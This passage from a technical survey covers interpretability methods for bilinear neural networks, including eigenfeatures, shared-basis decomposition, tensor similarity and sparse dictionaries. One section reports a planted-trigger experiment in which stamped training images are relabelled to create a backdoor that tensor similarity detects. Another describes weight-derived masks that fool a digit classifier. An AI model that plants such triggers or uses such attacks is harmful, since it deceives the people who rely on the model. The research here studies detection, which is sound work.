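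The lists are short in practice. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues kept only ten of the 300 eigenfeatures for each digit and lost less than 1% of the accuracy. They chose the ten with the largest eigenvalues, counting positive and negative ones together. The loss shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more. They later repeated the truncation on models with widths from 30 to 1,000, and keeping the same number of eigenfeatures gave similar accuracy at every width.

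Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenfeatures to attack the classifier. They wanted a pattern that would make other digits look like a 3 to the model when added to an image. Adding the eigenfeature itself could activate features of other digits too, because eigenfeatures of different digits overlap. They therefore took a set of top positive eigenfeatures and computed the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. For each eigenfeature vᵢ, this gives a mask mᵢ with

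vᵢ·mᵢ = 1 and vⱼ·mᵢ = 0 for every other vⱼ in the set

The masks for 3 don't look like a 3, but they lowered the model's accuracy much more than masks with the same pixel values in random positions, and they made it classify more images as 3s. In a model trained without noise, masks confined to the outer edge of the image also worked, even though fewer than 1% of the training images use those pixels. The researchers built the masks from the weights alone, so analysing one layer was enough to predict how the network would fail.

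### Finding output directions for an inner layer

The last layer of a classifier has a meaningful output direction for each class, but an inner layer has no such labels. Its outputs can still be decomposed one coordinate at a time, though the choice of coordinates is arbitrary.

The chosen directions also have to cover the whole output space, or part of what the layer does goes unexplained. Pearce and colleagues show that the interaction matrices for a complete set of directions can reconstruct the full bilinear tensor, even if the directions overlap. A layer of width 300 therefore requires at least 300 eigendecompositions and yields at least 90,000 eigenfeatures. This analysis doesn't show which directions matter to the rest of the network.

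A higher-order singular value decomposition can find output directions from the layer's own weights. In the simplest version, which Pearce and colleagues used, each interaction matrix becomes one row of a matrix F, as in ODT. An ordinary SVD then gives

F = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢqᵢᵀ

Each uᵢ is a direction in the layer's output space. Each qᵢ, reshaped into a square, is an interaction matrix with its own eigenfeatures. The singular value σᵢ measures how much of the layer's weight uᵢ and qᵢ together account for.

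In a single-layer MNIST model, the strongest output direction separated 1, 4 and 7, which all have a long upright stroke, from digits dominated by a horizontal stroke, especially 5. The next direction separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Several digits share these properties, but analysing each digit separately would not list them as shared. Weaker directions were harder to describe, and Pearce and colleagues did not find the results much more interpretable than the ordinary eigenfeatures of each digit. They expect the method to be more useful for models with many classes, but also to need more computation.

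An SVD can thus supply the missing directions for an inner layer, but it ranks them only by their size within that layer. The next layer may give a large output very little weight.

### Local size and weight in the whole network

Consider a network with three inputs and two layers:

h₁ = 10x₁², h₂ = 3x₂², h₃ = x₃²

y = 0.01h₁² + h₂² + 5h₃²

Substituting the first line into the second gives y = x₁⁴ + 9x₂⁴ + 5x₃⁴. We can rank the features between the layers in three ways. An SVD of the first layer ranks them by how strongly that layer produces them, an eigendecomposition of the second layer ranks them by how strongly they enter the next step, and ODT uses both. The table shows each feature's share of the squared weight.

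| Feature | First layer alone | Second layer alone | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 90.9% | Less than 0.1% | 0.9% |
| h₂ | 8.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
| h₃ | 0.9% | 96.2% | 23.4% |

Each ranking puts a different feature first. h₁ is first in the first layer's ranking but is almost cancelled by the second layer, and h₃ is first in the second layer's ranking but is produced only weakly by the first. The feature that matters most to the whole network, h₂, comes second in both local rankings. When all three inputs are 1, the true output is 15. Keeping only the top feature gives an output of 1 using the first layer's ranking, 5 using the second layer's and 9 using the whole network's. The local columns also depend on the arbitrary scale of the features between the layers, while the last column does not.

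Local rankings can also mislead in trained networks with ordinary architectures. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) examined how training had changed each weight matrix. In its larger model, of width 256, capturing 90% of the norm of the change took 44% to 50% of a matrix's singular directions. In one case, the leading directions captured 88% of the squared norm, but the information needed for the task was in the remaining 12%. Restoring performance took 80 to 100 or more directions per matrix, although the solution as a whole had a low-rank structure. ODT does not apply to such networks, so these results parallel the bilinear case but do not test it.

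A ranking by whole-network weight can still underrate important components, because it too measures size. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reviews studies in which small singular components inside transformers carried part of what the model had learned. It also describes optimal brain damage, a method from 1990 that ranks each parameter by how much the training error would rise without it. Removing the lowest-ranked parameters first harmed a network less than removing the smallest ones first. ODT's ranking takes into account the weights of later layers, but not the training error.

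### SVD and ODT on the house-number classifier

Dooms and colleagues compared local and whole-network rankings on their three-layer SVHN network. For each set of 256 directions between layers, they calculated the effective dimension, a count of how many directions carry most of the weight. They calculated it once from an SVD of the separate layers and once from ODT.

| Directions | SVD of each layer | ODT |
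|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the first bilinear layer | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Inputs to the second | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Inputs to the third | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Outputs of the third | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The singular values from the SVD had a very long tail, so no layer looked low-dimensional by itself, whereas the values from ODT dropped almost immediately. Dooms and colleagues conclude that the network's structure becomes visible only when one analyses the layers together.

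The constant input exaggerates the contrast by lowering the ODT figures for the early layers. Without it, those figures are about 14. Dooms and colleagues don't give SVD figures without the constant input, but we can calculate a lower bound. With the usual formula, (Σλ)²/Σλ², removing one direction can lower the effective dimension by at most 1. The SVD figures for the inputs to the three layers would therefore be at least 82, 165 and 99, or about six, twelve and seven times 14. These differences are large, but much smaller than the fortyfold and fiftyfold differences in the first two rows of the table.

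We can learn little about hierarchies from the last row, because the unembedding turns the third layer's 256 outputs into ten scores. At most ten output directions can therefore affect the answer, and ODT could not have found more. (The figure of 14 must therefore refer to the layers' inputs, not these outputs.) The SVD figure of 229.2 counts the layer's output directions whether or not the unembedding gives them any weight. Someone analysing the last layer alone would normally combine it with the unembedding first, as Pearce and colleagues do when they choose a digit, and would then also find at most ten output directions.

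The two columns may not use the same units either. Dooms and colleagues give no formula for the effective dimension, and ODT's eigenvalues are squared singular values. If they put σ into the formula for the SVD and σ² for ODT, the ODT figures would come out smaller even for identical spectra. For example, a spectrum with one σ of 1 and a hundred of 0.1 has an effective dimension of 60.5 when calculated from σ and 4.0 from σ².

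Other measurements support the low dimension that ODT found, whichever formula is used. Only a handful of directions contribute noticeably to the norm of the whole tensor, and the network kept its accuracy after losing about 70% of its directions. The comparison lacks an accuracy curve for the SVD. Removing the same number of directions by each ranking and testing both networks would show how much the whole-network ranking helps in practice.

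A reliable count of 14 features would not make the network readable, because those features can form 91 pairs and each feature may be a mixture that nobody recognises.

The most useful result of the whole-network analysis was that the first two layers are nearly linear, which Dooms and colleagues say local decompositions miss. The digit pictures depended on this near-linearity. The single-layer method could not have produced them by itself, because the last layer's inputs are not pixels.

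Layers may be the wrong units of analysis. Gauderis and colleagues point out that several layers can sometimes be collapsed into one, and that one computation can be spread over several layers, so the boundaries between layers need not separate meaningful steps. If a researcher divides a network in the wrong places, even a perfect description of every part may not explain the whole. A tree or a shared basis keeps the same layer boundaries, but it shows when a layer does little more than pass features on.

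### Choosing a method

Nobody has run all the available methods on the same network with the same measures. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls interpretability one of the least developed uses of tensor methods and gives no comparison table for the few existing works because they analyse different objects. The table below therefore compares the methods on what follows from the algebra. It assumes L layers of width h and a decomposition with nothing removed.

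| | Single-layer eigenanalysis | Local SVD | Eigenfeature tree | Shared basis (ODT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact for | One output of one layer | One whole layer | One output of the network | The whole network |
| Size | h features per output | h output directions, each with its own interaction matrix | Up to h^L first-layer features per output | h features per layer |
| Cross interactions | None | None after decomposing each interaction matrix | None within an interaction matrix, but later squaring multiplies features on a branch | Usually many |
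| Computing time | Order h³ per output | Order h⁴ per layer | Order h^(L+2) per output | Order h⁴ per layer |
| Output directions needed | Yes, for every layer studied | No | Only for the final output | Only for the final output |

By these estimates, ODT takes at most a constant factor longer than a local SVD, because both decompose an h × h² matrix for each layer, yet its ranking reflects the entire network. A full tree for one output of a two-layer network also takes time of order h⁴, but each further layer multiplies the time by h. The main difficulty for a reader is the number of features in the tree or the number of cross interactions in the shared basis.

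Analysing one layer at a time is enough when the network has only one bilinear layer, as in the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers. The tree for such a network is its list of eigenfeatures. It is also enough when a researcher already has a meaningful output direction and wants to know only how that layer computes it from its inputs. The inputs must also be understandable, or the result will be an exact formula whose terms the researcher can't interpret.

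Analysing the last layer alone can work in a deeper network if the layers below are nearly linear, because one can fold their linear parts into the embedding. The SVHN network may be such a case, but seeing this required analysing the whole network.

Single-layer analysis can also be useful for networks that are not polynomials. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes an activation function for gated layers that is meant to perform as well as standard ones while keeping the structure that makes bilinear weights interpretable. But a signed quadratic is not a polynomial, so substituting one of these layers into the next does not give an exact tree, and ODT does not apply.

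A hierarchy is needed when a question involves more than one layer that multiplies features. Removing inner features safely requires knowing their weight in the whole network, and explaining how a late feature arises from the pixels requires following the products through every layer in between.

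## How can a proposed hierarchy be checked?

A hierarchy of features is an explanation of how a network works, and it can fail in four ways. It may compute a different function from the network. It may compute the same function through different steps. It may depend on accidents of one training run, or on an arbitrary choice in how to write the weights. Or it may be correct but too long to follow.

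An eigenfeature tree or shared basis that keeps all its features always computes the network's function, because the algebra is exact. Rewriting the weights in terms of 300 randomly chosen independent directions also preserves the function. Matching outputs is therefore weak evidence for a complete hierarchy, and becomes informative only after some features are removed.

### One function, several hierarchies

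A proposed hierarchy can match a network's outputs perfectly and still describe the wrong steps. For example, one two-layer network could multiply x₁ by x₂ and square the result, while another could square each input and multiply the squares. Both compute x₁²x₂², so their outputs are always identical, but their inner features differ. The product x₁x₂ is negative when the inputs have opposite signs, while x₁² and x₂² don't depend on the signs.

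Mathematicians call this problem identifiability, which asks whether a function determines the weights that produced it. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) study networks whose hidden units square linear functions. They show that if no layer is wider than the one before and the network has at least two outputs, then for almost every choice of weights, only finitely many others produce the same function, not counting those that merely reorder or rescale the hidden units. They conjecture that the weights are usually unique in this sense. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) reports uniqueness for almost every choice of weights in polynomial networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

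These results don't settle the matter for bilinear hierarchies. They concern powers of single linear functions rather than products of two different ones, and for squares they leave out networks with one output, such as the score for a single digit. There the ambiguity is unavoidable, because

p² + q² = ((p + q)/√2)² + ((p − q)/√2)²

and any other rotation of p and q works too. According to *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025), a single layer of r squares has a family of alternatives with r(r − 1)/2 dimensions, which is 45 for ten squares. Eigenfeatures are unique only because the method insists on right angles (and then only if no two eigenvalues are equal). The function itself doesn't require right angles.

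"Almost every" also leaves room for exceptions, and Usevich and colleagues give one with two outputs, (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². The obvious hierarchy computes x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂², then squares both. But

(x₁² + x₂²)² − (x₁² − x₂²)² = (2x₁x₂)²

so a network could instead compute x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, square both, and get the other output by subtraction. Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, proves that this pair of outputs has exactly three inequivalent sets of weights if the weights may be complex numbers. The remaining hierarchy uses x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂. It needs complex weights because no two real squares can produce both quantities, as the worked example with h₁ and h₂ showed. A bilinear layer can produce both with real weights, by multiplying x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁ by x₂. All three hierarchies are therefore possible in an ordinary bilinear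 network with two hidden units per layer.

In Graziani's example, every hidden unit is active and none duplicates another, so inspecting one set of weights does not reveal the alternatives. The example relies on the fact that two squares can differ by a third square, as in 5² − 4² = 3². This coincidence can arise in bilinear networks, which are built on squares, but a version of Fermat's last theorem for polynomials rules it out for cubes and higher powers.

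Ordinary networks have similar problems. In small controlled experiments, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, found several valid explanations at every stage of a mechanistic analysis. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found circuits (subsets of a network's parts that carry out a task) that differed in structure but had the same function.

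### Tensor similarity

To find out whether two bilinear networks compute the same function, one could compare their unfolded tensors. The plain comparison fails on x₁²x₂². Each network's tensor has four input indices, one for each copy of the input, and the two networks put their weight in different places:

| Position in the tensor | (x₁x₂)² | (x₁²)(x₂²) | Either, after full symmetrisation |
|---|---|---|---|
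| 1122, 2211 | 0 | ½ each | ⅙ each |
| 1212, 1221, 2112, 2121 | ¼ each | 0 | ⅙ each |

The two tensors compute the same function, but the cosine between them is 0 because no position is nonzero in both. The entries at all six positions are multiplied by the same four numbers, so only their sum affects the output. Full symmetrisation averages each tensor over all 24 orderings of the four copies of the input. This spreads the weight evenly across the six positions, so the cosine becomes 1.

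Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues build tensor similarity on this idea. Fully symmetrised tensors correspond one to one with polynomials, and a cosine of 1 between two tensors means that one is a positive multiple of the other. Two networks therefore score 1 exactly when they compute the same function up to a positive scale.

They also propose a version with a more concrete meaning. Feed both networks random inputs with independent entries from a standard normal distribution, average the product of their outputs, and divide by the root mean square of each network's output. One can compute this average exactly from the weights. For polynomials A and B of degree n, it is

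E[A(x)B(x)] = Σₘ c(n, m) ⟨τᵐA, τᵐB⟩

where c(n, m) = C(n, 2m)² × ((2m − 1)!!)² × (n − 2m)!

On the right, A and B are the symmetrised tensors, the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and τ sets two indices equal and sums over them. The double factorial multiplies only odd numbers here, so 3!! is 3 × 1. For x₁²x₂² compared with itself, the terms for m = 0, 1 and 2 are 4, 4 and 1. Their sum, 9, matches the direct calculation, 3 × 3, because the average of x⁴ is 3 for each input.

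The terms with τ can change the score considerably. For example, the tensors of x₁² and x₂² don't overlap, so their plain cosine is 0, but their Gaussian score is ⅓ because both functions are never negative. The guarantee still holds, because if the average square of the polynomial A − λB is zero, it must be zero everywhere.

### The layer-by-layer calculation

Full symmetrisation quickly becomes impractical. A three-layer network has eight copies of its input, which have 40,320 orderings, and the reordered tensors no longer have the tree structure that makes them cheap to store. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore use a recursion that works up from the input. It keeps a matrix G of overlaps between the features of the two networks, starting with the identity. With subscripts for the two networks, each layer updates it as follows:

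G ← P_A[(W_A G W_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G V_Bᵀ) + (W_A G V_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G W_Bᵀ)]P_Bᵀ

The two products inside the brackets account for the two ways of pairing W and V, so the calculation symmetrises each layer. After the last layer, the trace of G is the inner product of the two networks. Repeating the calculation with each network paired with itself gives the norms by which to divide this inner product.

This shortcut weakens the guarantee for deep networks. In the x₁²x₂² example, x₁x₂ has no overlap with either x₁² or x₂², so G is zero after the first layer and stays zero, and the recursion gives two identical functions a score of 0. According to the paper's appendix, the recursion symmetrises within layers but not across them, whereas the guarantee in the main text assumes full symmetrisation. With the recursion, a score of 1 still proves that two deep networks compute the same function up to scale,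 but a low score doesn't prove that they differ. For a single layer, the two kinds of symmetrisation are the same, so the score is 1 exactly when the networks compute the same function up to scale.

This weakness is also useful. The recursion gives a score of 1 only if the unfolded tensors themselves match, which requires the features that each layer passes on to match too, up to a change of basis between layers. The score therefore gives information about a network's intermediate steps, which full symmetrisation ignores by design.

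### Tests on forgetting, addition and a planted trigger

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tried the measure on networks whose behaviour they had deliberately changed. In the first experiment, they trained a one-layer model on the house-number digits 0 to 4 and then added the other digits one at a time. They trained it for a further stage on all ten digits, then removed the 9s from the data and later put them back. Validation accuracy was between 83% and 85% at every stage. When they compared only the part of the tensor that scores a 9, the model trained after the 9s were removed resembled the earlier models that had not yet been trained on 9s. Its similarity to the models trained on 9s was about zero. Comparing the weight matrices entry by entry showed a much weaker pattern.

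The second experiment used addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to zero at 113. The model had one bilinear layer with 64 hidden units and trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 100,000 steps. It quickly memorised the training pairs, and later its accuracy on the other pairs jumped from chance to perfect, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Comparing checkpoints by tensor similarity showed three periods of training: initialisation, memorisation and the final solution. It also showed that the model was still changing after the jump in accuracy. The frequencies it used to represent numbers settled only near the end. The evidence is a figure showing similarities between checkpoints, not a summary score.

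The planted trigger gives the clearest numbers. The researchers stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and relabelled them all as 9. The model then classified 96% of stamped images as 9 and was 81% accurate on clean test images. For each measure, they took the average similarity among checkpoints on the same side of the change and subtracted the average between checkpoints on opposite sides. A larger difference means the measure separates the original model from the altered one more clearly.

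| What the measure compares | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Whole tensors | 0.24 |
| The part of the tensors that scores a 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on stamped images works best, but only someone who already knows the trigger can do it. Tensor similarity needs no images, but it requires a copy of the model from before the attack. Further training would also lower the similarity somewhat, so a difference of 0.24 would not by itself prove that someone had planted a trigger. The researchers say their experiments demonstrate the detection of changes more thoroughly than the identification of the components that cause them.

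All three experiments used one-layer models, for which it doesn't matter what the recursion misses. The paper's only test on a deeper model compared checkpoints of a two-layer attention model, but there was no known change to check the scores against.

### What the score says about a truncated hierarchy

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used this calculation to study changes during training, but it could also compare a network with a truncated version of itself. It would still apply because a network shortened by ODT is bilinear, and so is a pruned eigenfeature tree if we treat each branch total as one output of the first layer. The score would cover inputs that no test set contains, and comparing one digit at a time would show which digits truncation affected most.

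In the earlier ODT example, the network computed 2x₁⁴ + 3x₁²x₂², and truncation left only 2x₁⁴. The similarity between the two is 0.80 by the recursion, 0.85 after full symmetrisation and 0.95 by the Gaussian version. A score s corresponds to a relative error of √(1 − s²) after the best rescaling, so even at 0.95 the typical error on Gaussian inputs is 30% of the typical output, and at 0.99 it is still 14%.

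The error on real inputs can be much larger than that, since the discarded term produces nearly all of the output when x₁ is small and x₂ is large. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues examined the effect of the input distribution in small models that had to find the second-largest of four numbers. For eight of nine distributions, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of the models' real outputs. The correlation fell to 0.61 when the fourth number was always −10. That number was almost never the answer, so many of the weights didn't affect the models' outputs but still counted towards tensor similarity. The same is true of digit images to some degree, since pixels near the edge are rarely lit.

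Similarity ignores overall scale, so a truncated classifier that halves all ten scores still gets a 1. It gives the same answers, only less confidently. But if truncation halves only the score for 6, comparing each digit separately still gives a similarity of 1 for every digit, even though the classifier may now answer differently. Comparing the whole tensors would reveal the change.

Even a perfect score would not show that anyone can interpret the features, or that a label such as "top stroke of a 5" is accurate.

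### Matching the network's own steps

Gauderis and colleagues propose a requirement called compositional faithfulness, which applies to the parts of an explanation and how they fit together. The explanation of each part must contain enough detail to reconstruct what that part computes, within a chosen tolerance. Describing a layer as "a mathematical function" is true but fails the requirement, because nobody could rebuild the layer from that description. If every reconstruction is exact, combining them reproduces the whole network.

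Under this standard, (x₁²)(x₂²) is a wrong explanation of a network that computes (x₁x₂)², even though it predicts every output. Intervening on the inner features would reveal the mistake. Doubling x₁x₂ before the second layer quadruples the output, whereas doubling x₁² in a network that computes (x₁²)(x₂²) only doubles it. Gauderis and colleagues note that one can measure a reconstruction's error on natural data or on data from such interventions, and that only measuring it on the intervention data makes an explanation causally faithful.

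The requirement also lets us grade verbal labels. Someone given the label "top stroke of a 5" could draw a stroke detector, use it in place of the real feature, and measure how far its values are from the network's. For the digit pictures traced through the SVHN network, the check would compare each picture's predicted value with its eigenvector's true value.

Small errors in the parts of a hierarchy can produce a large error in the output. In a three-layer network without constant inputs, the output is a polynomial of degree eight, so if every input to the first layer is 1% too large, the output is about 8% too large. Errors can grow much more when large contributions nearly cancel. A truncated hierarchy therefore needs checks on both its parts and the complete network.

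### Stability, known rules and attacks

Pearce and colleagues checked their one-layer digit classifiers for stability, tried the method on a task with a known answer, and used a classifier's eigenfeatures to attack it. Top eigenfeatures from different runs had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, averaged over all digits and five runs for each model size. The similarity tended to be higher for larger models, and models of different but similar widths also had mostly similar top features.

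A tree's features can change even without retraining, because they depend on the arbitrary scaling between layers. A researcher could test the tree and ODT with little compute by applying random changes of basis between the layers of one network and rebuilding the hierarchy each time. Features with nearly equal eigenvalues would still need care, since a tiny change in the weights can rotate them into each other. In a tree, rotating a second-layer feature also changes every first-layer feature beneath it.

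The task with a known answer, which involved a particular handwritten 1 and its negative, came from a public challenge to find the rule a trained network used to label images. An earlier solution had needed the dataset and a hint about what to look for. Pearce and colleagues needed neither, but they had to train their own bilinear model because their method doesn't work on the original network. A single eigenfeature accounted for almost all of this model's behaviour. The remaining features fitted quirks of the training images and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

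A known labelling rule is not enough to extend this check to several layers. If the rule were x₁²x₂², a trained network could learn either hierarchy, and a method that returned (x₁²)(x₂²) might be describing the network correctly. The researcher would have to set the weights to known values, or use interventions to establish which steps the network had learned. The worked example y = h₁h₂ is a very small test of this kind, and neither the tree nor ODT recovered its single multiplication.

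The attack with masks computed from the weights is stronger evidence than a picture of an eigenfeature, because the eigenfeatures predicted its effect on images that were not used to find them.

A similar attack through a tree would be limited by the number of features. With ten eigenfeatures kept at each step, a two-layer classifier has 1,000 first-layer features in a 300-dimensional space, so in general no mask can activate one of them without activating any of the others. A shared basis has at most 300 features, so a mask can always activate one alone, though its effect on the output would depend on the cross interactions.

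Published work on multilayer bilinear hierarchies appears to include no equivalent of any of these three tests. For their three-layer network, Dooms and colleagues rely on ODT's error bound, the accuracy after truncation and how the traced digits look.

### How long is the explanation?

Gauderis and colleagues measure the length of an explanation in bits, as if one person had to send it to another:

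description length = wiring + parts + interpretation

Representation complexity is the length of a description of which parts connect and what each part computes. It depends only on the model and the chosen code. Interpretation complexity is the length of the description needed to relate the parts to concepts a person already has, so it varies from reader to reader. The sum of the two is an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible explanation, so lowering it doesn't prove that the shortest explanation has become shorter.

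One worked example is a small linear classifier that reads 64 features and identifies two animals and two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire in the diagram counts as 16. One large matrix takes 2,096 bits. A version in which the animal and colour outputs share some intermediate features takes 1,824. The colour output doesn't really depend on the shared features, so that connection can be cut. This removes eight weights and one wire, leaving 1,744 bits. Under the parsimony criterion, a shorter version is better if the saving is at least as large as any increase in interpretation complexity. Separating animals from colours makes the parts no harder to interpret, so the 1,744-bit version is better.

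We can apply the same prices to the eigenfeature tree for one digit in a two-layer network of width 300. The network's own description has 315,150 numbers and costs about 2.5 million bits. The full tree has 27 million numbers. If every feature also costs one box and one wire, the total is about 220 million bits, or 87 times as much. Splitting layers into simple squares has made the explanation longer, because the tree writes out so many versions of the same first layer. Pruning helps at first, but the benefit disappears with depth:

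| Bilinear layers | Network's own description | Tree with ten eigenfeatures kept at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.5 million bits | 0.24 million bits |
| Three | 4.7 million bits | 2.4 million bits |
| Four | 6.8 million bits | 24.4 million bits |

These totals don't measure accuracy. Gauderis and colleagues compare explanations only if they meet the same standard of faithfulness. Nobody has reported how accurate such a pruned tree is, so the savings for two and three layers may not be real.

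The answer also depends on what counts as a part. Suppose ODT keeps 20 features at the input and 20 between the layers. Encoding the numbers then takes about 83,000 bits. If each layer counts as one part, encoding the connections adds almost nothing. If each of the 4,410 possible interactions needs its own connection, encoding them takes another 71,000 bits. The second total seems closer to the effort of reading a dense interaction matrix, but the formula doesn't determine which one to use.

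### Does shorter mean easier to understand?

A compact description may be harder for people to understand than a longer one. A compressed computer file is an extreme case. Gauderis and colleagues accept this objection, and give the example of replacing parts that have a simple linear relation to human concepts with fewer parts that have a nonlinear one. They also concede that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power.

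They respond by building the preference for understandable explanations into the code. If people find sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical descriptions easier to understand, the code should make such descriptions shorter. They prove that if a shorter code length always goes with an interpretation that is no harder to understand, then every refinement that shortens the representation satisfies the parsimony criterion. They add that the proof doesn't assume networks are understandable. If a network had no simpler interpretation, the search for a shorter description would fail.

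The proof is sound, but the difficulty is now in choosing the code. A failed search is informative only if the code ranks descriptions in the same order as human readers do. This has to be tested empirically, and nobody has measured it for eigenfeatures.

Another reply to the worry about complicated wiring is based on a mathematical result that every function a computer can calculate efficiently can be split into a manageable number of parts, each with only a few inputs. This gives a reason to expect that a short diagram exists for what a trained network does. It doesn't give a reason to expect that repeated eigendecomposition will find that diagram, and the method failed to do so for y = h₁h₂.

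## Can a learned dictionary supply better building blocks than eigenvectors?

Neither the eigenfeature tree nor ODT recovered "multiply h₁ by h₂" from a network that does exactly that. Part of the difficulty is that the eigenfeatures of an interaction matrix must be at right angles, and a matrix with 300 rows has only 300 of them, while the patterns a network uses may overlap and may outnumber its dimensions. Nearly every eigenfeature also responds at least slightly to nearly every input, so it is hard to tell which few were involved in a particular answer.

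A learned dictionary is a list of feature directions that researchers find by training a second model on the network's activations. The directions can meet at any angle and can far outnumber the layer's dimensions, and only a few are active at once. But the dictionary depends on its training data and reproduces the activations only approximately.

### More features than dimensions

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works if few features are present at once, because the overlaps then cause little interference.

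The weights alone may not reveal features in superposition. Suppose a layer has two inputs and three features, each of length 1 and at 120 degrees to the others, and its output responds equally to all three:

(f₁·x)² + (f₂·x)² + (f₃·x)² = 1.5(x₁² + x₂²)

The interaction matrix is 1.5 times the identity, so every direction is an eigenvector. Software will return two perpendicular directions, and at most one of them can be a real feature. A different decomposition of the matrix wouldn't help, because five evenly spaced features with suitable weights would give the same matrix. But if each input in the data contains only one of the three features, the activations lie along three lines, and a method that looks for such lines can find them.

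A sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for this. Its encoder computes one number for each feature in the dictionary, z = ReLU(Ex), and many versions keep only the k largest numbers and set the rest to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions:

x̂ = Σᵢ zᵢfᵢ

Training adjusts E and the directions fᵢ to bring x̂ close to x. Ideally, each feature then responds to a single concept, which researchers identify by reading the texts that activate it most. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) attributes the features' clearer meanings to the dictionary having many more features than the activation has dimensions.

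### Rewriting a layer between two dictionaries

Train one dictionary on a bilinear layer's inputs and another on its outputs. Output feature a has an encoder direction eₐ, which can serve as an output direction for the layer and gives the interaction matrix Mₐ = Σₖ eₐₖBₖ. Replacing x with Σᵢ zᵢfᵢ in xᵀMₐx gives

zₐ(out) = ReLU(Σᵢ Σⱼ Tₐᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ), where Tₐᵢⱼ = fᵢᵀMₐfⱼ

Pearce and colleagues apply their rule fᵀMg, which works for any chosen features, to an input dictionary and an output dictionary. Each output feature becomes a sum of products of named input features, with coefficients that come from the layer's weights and the two dictionaries without further fitting. If the output dictionary keeps only its k largest values, they are selected after these sums are computed.

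Using a dictionary makes the table of coefficients larger. A layer with 512 inputs has 131,328 distinct pairs of inputs for each output, while a dictionary of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million pairs. But if only 30 features are active on a given word, at most 465 of those pairs have a nonzero product, so an explanation of the layer's response to that word can still be short.

The formula would be exact if x̂ were equal to x. Writing x = x̂ + ε, where ε is what the dictionary missed, gives

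xᵀMₐx = x̂ᵀMₐx̂ + 2x̂ᵀMₐε + εᵀMₐε

Only the first term consists of products of named features. In the second term, each named feature interacts with the unexplained remainder.

### A circuit for "not"

Pearce and colleagues tried the formula on a six-layer transformer with bilinear layers and about 33 million parameters, trained on a collection of short, simple stories called TinyStories. Each of their dictionaries had 2,048 features, with 30 active at a time. In layer 4 they found two output features that respond to words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One makes the model more likely to continue with a positive word such as "good" or "safe", and the other with a negative word such as "bad" or "hurt". They call these the not-good and not-bad features. The two features point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

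The strongest interactions behind the not-good feature resemble a logical AND. Input features for negation words interact strongly with input features that favour negative words, and neither kind interacts much with itself. The layer therefore activates not-good when the current word is a negation and the text before it made a negative word likely. For example, a sad story that reaches "it was not" can continue with "good" and stay sad.

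Two eigenvalues of the same interaction matrix stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A single product would give this pattern, just as x₁x₂ split into a positive and a negative square of equal weight. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenfeatures about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation feature is also active, the positive contribution outweighs the negative one. The eigenfeatures alone would have shown only a sum and a difference of the two factors. The dictionary let the researchers name the factors themselves, which the analysis of h₁h₂ did not do.

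An approximation that used only these two eigenfeatures had a correlation of 0.66 with the real activation of not-good, and 0.76 on inputs where not-good was active. Even the higher correlation leaves about 42% of the variance unexplained. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, and they don't report disabling its interactions to see whether the model stops choosing "good" after "not".

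### How many eigenfeatures does a dictionary feature need?

Pearce and colleagues repeated the approximation for many output features in three models to see how common such simple structure is. One was the TinyStories model, and the other two were trained on web text and had 162 million and 335 million parameters. This test uses a dictionary only to choose output directions. The inputs are the network's real activations, so the dictionary's errors don't distort them.

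A single eigenfeature gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the output feature's real activation. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. These figures cover only inputs on which the output feature was active, and correlations on other inputs were generally lower. A few eigenfeatures can therefore often predict how strongly an active feature responds, but the test does not show that they can predict whether a feature is active.

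The result also depends on how long the dictionary has trained. The researchers trained five dictionaries on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenfeatures:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

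The network is the same in every column, so the change comes entirely from the dictionary. Someone who stopped after the shortest run would have concluded that the layer's computation was tangled, and would have seen little in the reconstruction error to suggest otherwise. The average was still rising at the end, so even the longest run may make the layer look more complicated than it is.

### Autoencoders with quadratic latents

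An ordinary autoencoder rebuilds x, while a bilinear autoencoder rebuilds xxᵀ, the table of all products of two entries of x. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use latents (the numbers in an autoencoder's internal code) that are products of two linear functions:

zⱼ = (lⱼ·x)(rⱼ·x) = xᵀAⱼx

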